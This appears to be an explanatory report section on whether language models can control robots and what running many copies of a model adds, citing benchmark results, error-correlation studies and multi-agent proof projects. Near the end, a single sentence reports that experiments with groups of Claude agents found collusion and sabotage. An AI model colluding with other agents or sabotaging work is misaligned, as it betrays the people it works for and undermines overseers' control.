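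Cai and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra more help by having it study recorded examples and write itself notes and small programs before each test, while its weights stayed fixed. Zhang and colleagues had found that showing the model a single example of a task didn't help, but giving it ten examples and time to study them did. In this setup, notes raised its success rate on RoboDojo from 15.6% to 29.7%.

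They also tried combining GPT-6 Astra with π0.5, a policy that succeeded in 6.9% of attempts by itself. When GPT-6 Astra only set goals for π0.5 to carry out, the rate was 5.8%, so good instructions didn't help because π0.5 couldn't follow them. When GPT-6 Astra reviewed the proposed movements and could change or reject them, the rate rose to as much as 25.8%, and to 54.2% with the notes as well.

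GPT-6 Astra, using its notes but not π0.5, reached 81.9% when it was allowed ten times the usual number of steps. The human experts reached 76.0%, but they had to stay within the normal limits, which allow 8 to 76 seconds of movement. The simulator also paused whenever the model was thinking, and an average attempt under the longer limit took more than three hours. So the model can find a way to do most of these tasks if nothing happens while it thinks and it can keep retrying.

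GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 37% of its attempts at the 100 chores in the 2026 BEHAVIOR contest, under the normal limit. It attempted each chore only once, so the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way, and its result is roughly level with the runner-up's 41.2%. The runner-up's developers, He and colleagues, report that the GPT-6 Astra system used an average of over 70 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) and took over 400 minutes per task, including preparation. By Cai and colleagues' rule of thumb of $1 per million tokens, that is about $70 per chore. Human operators of the same robot finished a chore in about six minutes.

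Cheaper combinations exist, but researchers have tested them on fewer chores. He and colleagues describe one in which GPT-5.5 directed π0.5 and a conventional motion planner. It succeeded in 43.3% of attempts at six selected chores. Another combination used a Qwen model with human-written prompts and met 44.5% of the goal conditions on ten chores.

### Language models with real arms

Mistakes have worse consequences on real robots than in simulation. Zhang and colleagues stopped their real-robot tests of GPT-6 Astra after 33 recorded attempts because its unsafe commands had damaged equipment. Cai and colleagues tested the model on eight robots, without examples but with written guidance from people. It moved rigid objects successfully in 17 of 18 attempts but failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug. On a humanoid robot, the model spent about 90% of each run thinking, and a single attempt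 at handling an object took more than an hour.

*The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of models on a real robot. Nine general models controlled a two-armed robot on six RoboDojo tasks, with 20 attempts per task and at most 40 actions per attempt. The best models earned 45% to 48% of the points for partial progress but seldom finished a task. GPT-6 Astra graded the videos, including those of its own attempts, which is a weakness of the study.

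Some of the differences between models came from how well they reasoned about the hardware. The bowls' walls were so thin that the gripper gave the same reading whether or not it was holding one. The stronger models lifted the bowl to check. The weaker ones often concluded that they had missed, then wasted actions gripping a bowl they already held. All five stronger models stacked the bowls in at least 70% of attempts, while none of the four weaker ones did so in more than 25%.

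In another task, a robot had to stand bottles upright, and the setup probably caused the models' poor results. The bottles were almost out of reach, and the software limited how far the grippers could tilt. In 180 attempts, the models stood up one bottle 6 times and never stood up two. No person tried the task with the same setup, so it is unclear whether anyone could have done better.

Leet and colleagues also describe an experiment by Jia and colleagues that used the same make of arm under more generous conditions. GPT-6 Astra could write its own control programs and take tens of minutes. It succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight setups, which included assembling parts and folding a towel. Whether language models can control robots therefore depends a lot on how much time they have.

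The best partial score doubled about every 54 days between July and October 2026. That pace can't last, because one more doubling would bring the score to about 96%, but the models are improving fast.

### Bad decisions and clumsy movements

*Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) breaks down why such robots fail. In their system, a planner chose the steps and a trained policy carried them out. The policy succeeded in 80% of single tasks, but the whole system completed only 19 of 100 longer ones. Errors adding up over many steps would explain much of that drop. If each step independently had an 80% chance of success, a seven-step task would succeed about 21% of the time ($0.8^7 \approx 0.21$).

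Planning errors, such as choosing the wrong object or losing track of what the robot had already done, caused 17 of the 81 failures. Navigation problems caused another 21, often because the robot stopped where it couldn't properly reach the target. The other 43 were failures of the final grasp or movement. Only these, more than half of the total, were physical in the narrow sense.

Wang and colleagues then added a summary of a demonstration, a memory of earlier camera images, a check that the robot was standing in a suitable place, and small corrections to the gripper's position. The success rate rose from 19% to 47% with the same policy and arms. On two real tasks, it rose from 5 of 20 attempts to 13 of 20.

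Cai and colleagues also built something close to the coffee test. In a simulated apartment, GPT-6 Astra controlled a robot and was given tasks such as making breakfast, with no examples to study. The simulation kept running while the model thought. While putting away groceries, it left the fridge open for nearly eight minutes. It repeatedly pushed a tap handle that it needed to turn, and the sink overflowed. It correctly decided to turn off the burner once an egg had set, but acted about 90 seconds too late, and the egg burned.

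These are a few selected episodes, not success rates, and nobody has tested how a person would do with the same robot. But the three mistakes came mainly from the model losing track of something it had opened, failing to work out how an unfamiliar object moved, and processing too slowly for a hot pan, rather than from weak or clumsy hands.

### What each side should conclude

Chen, Belkin and colleagues can still argue that a mind doesn't need a body, but they can't attribute the robots' failures to poor limbs, because people succeeded with the same robot arms. Their definition covers only cognitive tasks, but remembering that a fridge is open or working out how to use a tap is surely cognitive, so some of the evidence from robots counts against AI even under that definition.

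The checklist by Hendrycks and colleagues has a similar problem. It already covers working memory and visual reasoning, so it should detect some of these weaknesses without a robot. It would probably miss others, such as acting on a minute-old picture of the kitchen, because most of its questions don't change while the AI works out an answer.

AI has a narrower range of physical skills than an adult, and RoboDojo suggests that control is a large part of the reason. But a language model's knowledge can be useful in a robot. In September, GPT-6 Astra beat every trained policy on a public robot benchmark, although it still couldn't insert a plug. Physical skill should count as one area of general ability among many rather than as a condition of general intelligence, because that condition would exclude Stephen Hawking.

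The weight given to physical skill may matter more than whether it is included. If Hendrycks and colleagues added it as an eleventh area with the same weight as the others, and GPT-5 scored zero, its total would fall only from 57% to 52%. If the test instead listed what an adult does on an ordinary day, it would include washing, dressing, cooking, driving and cleaning, and a language model without a robot would fail most of it.

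## What running many copies adds to a model's range

When researchers had GPT-6 Astra control real robots, it failed all 11 of its attempts to insert a plug. OpenAI could run a thousand copies of it, but that would help only if each attempt had some chance of success. If that chance were small, some of the thousand attempts would still almost certainly work. Eleven attempts are too few to show whether there is any chance, because a robot that succeeds one time in five would still fail 11 times in a row about 9% of the time.

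Running more copies of a model always produces more output, but it widens the range of abilities only if the copies together can complete a kind of task that one copy can't. Most studies compare a group of copies, or a group of different models, with a single copy, and a few also include groups of people.

### Repeated tries

Suppose a model completes a task in a share $p$ of its attempts, and $k$ copies try it independently. The chance that at least one succeeds is

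$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If each copy independently has a chance $p = 0.1$ of completing a task, at least one of 20 copies will complete it 88% of the time. If $p = 0$, no number of copies will complete it. A task with $p = 0.001$ would look impossible in any ordinary test, but at least one of 1,000 copies would complete it 63% of the time. Running many copies can therefore add tasks at the edge of a model's ability to its range.

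How much extra copies add depends on how a model's successes are spread across tasks, not just on its average success rate. Suppose a model averages 10% on ten tasks. If it has a 10% chance at each one, 20 copies will together complete about nine of them. If it always completes one task and never completes the others, 20 copies will still complete only one. Real models are somewhere in between. GPT-5 had mixed results on only about a third of METR's two-hour software tasks, so repeated tries would mainly have helped with those.

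Somebody also has to recognise the successful attempt. This is easy for a formal proof, because a program such as Lean can reject 999 bad proofs and keep the good one. It is much harder for a poster or a research plan. Suppose a model gets a task right 10% of the time, and a judge accepts every right result but also a tenth of the wrong ones. Out of 100 results, the judge accepts 10 right ones and 9 wrong ones, so an accepted result is right only 53% of the time. Running more copies would produce more accepted results without improving that percentage. The automated judge for the Remote Labor Index was worse, since at most about a third of the GPT-5.5 projects it accepted were good enough.

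*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of all 15 got only 84.3% right, less than the best single model's 90.5%. The 98.4% is less impressive than it sounds if each question had four options, because 15 models guessing at random would then include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time.

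Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, removed this kind of luck by asking the same science questions with and without answer options. With options, at least one model got each question right. Without them, every model got the same 10 of 79 questions wrong. Multiple-choice tests can therefore make a group of models seem to know things that none of them knows.

Chen also tested whether software could predict which of 15 models to trust on each question. Choosing perfectly for every question would have given a score of 96.7%, against 92.3% for the best single model. Three trained programs achieved little or none of that gain, and one made the results clearly worse. GPT-5-mini, given a description of each model's strengths, sent every question to the same model.

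### How many opinions a group is worth

If nobody can check the answers, the natural alternative is a vote. Condorcet proved in 1785 that a large enough group will almost always answer a yes-or-no question correctly by majority vote if each voter is right more than half the time and makes mistakes independently. The mistakes made by copies of a model are not very independent, because the copies learned the same things from the same text.

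A standard formula measures the damage. Averaging $n$ estimates, each with error variance $\sigma^2$ and with a correlation of $r$ between the errors of every pair, leaves an error variance of $\sigma^2(1+(n-1)r)/n$. The same number of fully independent estimates would leave only $\sigma^2/n$. The group is therefore worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent opinions. For 100 copies with $r = 0.5$, this is $100/50.5$, or about two. It can never exceed $1/r$, so a million copies would also be worth about two.

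In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models worth about 2.2 independent ones. Kohli estimated that independent voters with the same individual error rates would together have got about 94% right. The actual panel got 72.0%, and its best member got 71.8% alone. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

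People's errors are correlated too, but apparently less so. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones on such tasks. This estimate is probably too high, because the "correct" answer was whatever most of 100 people had said, so a mistake that most of them shared counted as correct.

Forecasting avoids that problem because events show which forecasts were right. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o with a Claude and a Gemini model on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The three were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters by the formula. Earlier research on human forecasters typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3.

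| Group | Task | Correlation of errors | Most independent opinions any number could be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated answers from one model (Chen) | Hard exam questions | 0.80 | 1.3 |
| Different models of similar accuracy (Chen) | Hard exam questions | 0.42 | 2.4 |
| Nine models (Kohli) | Relations between sentences | 0.39 | 2.6 |
| Three models (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*) | Forecasts | 0.77 | 1.3 |
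| People (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*) | Forecasts | 0.1–0.3 | 3–10 |

The correlations depend on the task, so only rows about the same task are directly comparable. Correlation also limits human crowds. A hundred forecasters with a correlation of 0.2 are about as useful as five independent ones.

Most of these models are at least a year old, but better models may not be more independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. In the Colombian law test, the figure was 87%.

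Some of these shared mistakes could come from errors in the answer key, since every good model would be marked wrong on the same items. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this in a set of rough numerical estimates. An audit flagged 5.5% of the items as possible errors in the key, and removing them changed the average shared error by only about 5%. The study also found that averaging repeated answers from one model removes the roughly random scatter around that model's usual answer. But the usual answers of different models tend to be wrong in the same direction on the same items, so averaging more models leaves most of that error in place.

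### Whether copies have different ideas

On open-ended tasks, variety can be more useful than agreement. A company looking for a slogan would like 50 copies of a model to suggest 50 different slogans.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) asked 25 models for 50 answers to each of many open-ended prompts. When the prompt was to write a metaphor about time, the 1,250 answers fell into two main groups. Across prompts, the 50 most similar answers came from about eight models on average, so different models gave similar answers too.

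*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) questions how much this proves. It repeats the time experiment with 15 newer models and finds five lines of evidence against the original conclusion. It also objects that the original study measured no human answers and set its baseline for similarity too low. Software that compares texts will rate any two metaphors about time as somewhat similar because they share a topic. As a fairer baseline, the paper suggests the similarity between two answers to the same prompt that express different ideas.

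A month later, *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) supplied the missing human answers. It tested 23 models in 13 languages and found that the models' answers were more alike than people's in every language. On its similarity scale, two answers from the same model averaged 0.857 and two from different models averaged 0.750, so switching models brings more variety than asking the same model again. But most pairs of models still gave answers more alike than people's, which is decent evidence that a group of people has a wider range of ideas than a group of models the same size.

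Copies that answer separately may also make a model look less inventive than it is. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues, 2026) tested models that could see their own earlier ideas and had to add a new one each time, until they repeated themselves or stopped making sense. With extended reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced up to about 35 ideas per question on average. One copy that can see its earlier ideas might therefore offer more variety than 35 copies that answer separately.

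### Mixing different models

Chen ran a fairly clean comparison between adding copies and adding other models. One group had three answers from the best model, and the other had one answer from each of three different models of similar accuracy. The mixed group scored 2.7 percentage points higher on average. On competition mathematics, where the models' errors were more alike, the advantage was 2.0 points and could have been luck.

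Combining models of unequal quality can give worse answers than using the best one alone. Chen tested all 455 possible trios from 15 models of varying quality. On hard questions, a trio's majority vote scored 10 points below its best member on average, because two weaker models often outvoted a stronger one.

Mathur and colleagues found something similar for generating ideas. The five best models produced more valid ideas by taking turns adding to one list than any of them did alone. But a group made up of the best model from each of five companies did worse than the best single model, so diversity helped only if every member was good enough to contribute.

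They also tried sending each question to the model that was best in its scientific field, and report that this matched or beat the best single model in every field. But they picked the specialists by their scores on the same benchmark, which guarantees that result. In their most successful arrangement, all five models proposed an idea at every step and another model chose the best one. This took at least five proposals for each idea kept, compared with one for a single model, so part of the gain may come from the extra attempts.

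Different models together can in principle solve a wider range of problems than any one of them. On 330 competition mathematics problems, the best of Chen's 67 models solved 83.6%, while 94.8% (all but 17) were solved by at least one model. Achieving that higher score would require someone to identify the right answer among the models' answers.

### Proofs by teams of agents

A team can also divide a job that is too long for one copy. The clearest cases are projects in which agents rewrite famous human proofs in enough detail for the computer program Lean to check every step.

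In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ for any $n$ greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, and mathematicians had expected a computer-checked version to take years. Anthropic reports that the agents wrote 13 million lines of code and about six billion tokens, and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. People wrote the one-line statement of the goal and sometimes set priorities, such as asking the agents to finish Mazur's theorem soon, but they wrote none of the mathematics.

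The agents failed at first. They lost track of what was finished and stopped working together effectively. The project succeeded after they moved to Prove2Me, a platform that shows how each statement depends on smaller ones and which of those still need a proof.

Axiom Math took on an even longer proof, the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days. People were more involved than in the Fermat project. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) lists 31 human contributors, and the agents started from a blueprint.

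In November, Anthropic repeated the Fermat proof with 1,000 agents running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2, one of which led the other 999. Martin (2026) reports in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that the run took 28.7 hours and that no researcher steered it. The agents had a head start because Anthropic gave them 60 statements to prove, which outlined the proof, and 47 lemmas that the earlier team had already proved.

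| Project | Agents | Time | Lines of Lean code | What people provided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat, August 2026 | Dozens | 11 days | 13 million | The goal and occasional priorities |
| Finite simple groups, October 2026 | Dozens | 24 days | 43.1 million | A blueprint and direction by staff |
| Fermat again, November 2026 | 1,000 | 28.7 hours | About 2 million | 60 statements and 47 proved lemmas |

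The repeat was about nine times as fast as the original, but it doesn't show how much the extra agents contributed, because it also used a newer model and part of the work was already done.

In these projects, running many copies mostly increased output. A single copy writing 100 tokens a second nonstop would need almost two years to write six billion tokens. If it could keep track of the work for that long, it might produce the same proof. In practice it probably couldn't, so the team did something that one copy could not do alone, even though one copy could do each piece. Teams of people also do things that no member could do alone, such as building a cathedral.

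It is less clear whether the teams showed any new mathematical ability. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who has a five-year grant for the same task, thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. The agents followed a known argument. In the other project, Axiom's team went a little further. It had to resolve 34 significant departures from the published proofs and also produced a new result in group theory.

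Copies of a model can correct each other even when their answers are highly correlated. In the Fermat project, before an agent tried to prove a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true, and they caught several false statements early. On the third day, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, one agent pointed out an error in another's plan, and the second agent, which had the same weights, checked the objection and dropped the plan. An agent checking a finished claim has a different task from one inventing it, and may notice what the first agent overlooked.

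### Coordination and cost

A badly organised team of agents can be busy and achieve little. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin describes how Cursor had teams of agents rebuild the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual. Planner agents divided up the work and worker agents wrote the code. Cursor ran an old and a new version of the team software with the same models and time limit. After four hours, the databases built with the new version gave correct results on 73% to 85% of the test queries, compared with 11% to 77% for the old version.

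One old team of agents saved changes to its code about 70 times as often as the team that replaced it during the first two hours, but most of this work seems to have been wasted. The agents kept editing the same files and had more than 70,000 conflicting changes by the time Cursor stopped the run. They also built three separate packages for the same database language. The new team had fewer than a thousand conflicts in four hours, partly because a neutral agent settled them and partly because planners recorded their decisions in shared documents.

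This experiment compares two ways of organising a team, so it doesn't show how a team compares with a single agent. Cursor also ran two models, each working alone, but graded their work only informally. Anthropic's office shop comes closer to comparing a team with a single agent. Adding a second agent there helped less than better procedures did.

These results count against Bostrom's idea that copies with a common goal would avoid such coordination problems, because the agents shared a goal and still duplicated each other's work. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when one uses another like a tool, with a clear request and result. They do worse as long-lived equals with their own goals and no one in charge. Experiments with groups of Claude agents found collusion and sabotage as well as failures to coordinate.

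The cost varies widely with the choice of models. Cursor's successful SQLite runs cost between $1,339 and $10,565, although their quality was similar. The cheapest run used Claude Opus 4.8 to plan and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 to write the code, and its workers cost $411 in total. The most expensive run used GPT-5.5 throughout, and its workers cost $9,373.

Anthropic's 1,000 agents wrote about two billion tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a list price of $40 per million output tokens, so this output would cost about $80,000, or roughly $2.80 per agent per hour. The text the agents read would cost extra.

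### Computing power, text and bodies

At $2.80 an hour, a million agents working all year would cost about $25 billion. Amodei's country of 50 million geniuses would cost about $1.2 trillion a year, and more if each worked much faster than these agents did. Prices are falling quickly, but the number of chips also limits how many copies can run at once. In *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, and it expects growth to slow. Even at the same pace, a thousandfold increase would take four and a half years.

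Adding copies also makes it harder for them to keep up with each other. While they work, they can't average their weights as they do in training, which was the advantage Hinton described, so they have to write to each other. If each of 1,000 agents sent everyone else a 100-word update every hour, each agent would have to read about 100,000 words an hour. Anthropic's agents therefore used a shared database to claim tasks and leave notes, so that each could look up only what it needed. When Anthropic ran all the agents on one machine, more than half of the 100-agent runs had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.

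Robots add a more basic limit, because a company can copy a robot's software in minutes but has to build each robot. Humanoid robots are still so few that most of a million copies of a good control policy would have no robot to run. Repeated tries are also riskier in the physical world, because a failed try can burn an egg or damage a robot, while a rejected proof does no harm. The formula for at least one success assumes that failures are harmless.

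### Specialised copies

People have a wide range of abilities as a group because they do different jobs. A company can also give copies of a model different instructions, tools or training, but not all of these make the copies differ the way a surgeon differs from an electrician.

Copies that differ only in their instructions add the least to a model's range. When Cursor used GPT-5.5 for both planning and coding, every agent had the same weights, so any planner could have been a worker. Dividing the roles still helped, probably because a planner could keep the whole project in view while each worker focused on one small part. Adam Smith noted a similar benefit in 1776, arguing that workers save time by not switching between jobs. But Smith also thought that repeating one job makes workers more skilful, and a copy with fixed weights doesn't improve that way unless it keeps notes.

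Tools can increase the kinds of task a copy can do. A copy connected to an automated laboratory can run experiments, and one with a phone line can call suppliers. But any other copy could do the same with the same connection, whereas an electrician given a scalpel could not do a surgeon's work. A fair count should therefore credit one copy with everything it could do using any tool available to it, and having many copies with different tools adds little to that count.

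Extra training is closest to human specialisation because it changes the weights, which can give one version of a model a skill that the others lack. Cursor's cheapest team similarly combined two separately developed models, but this was mainly a way to save money, since teams that used one model throughout also eventually passed all the tests.

A human specialist's training also stays with that person. Cursor's agents shared a folder of lessons that every new agent read at the start, so what one agent learned about the project was available to all of them. Developers can also share added training by giving every copy the specialised model's weights. They may still keep specialised versions because these are cheaper to run, or because training a model for one job makes it worse at another. A hospital needs several specialists partly because a person takes years to learn one speciality, and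 that reason mostly disappears if one set of weights can hold every speciality.
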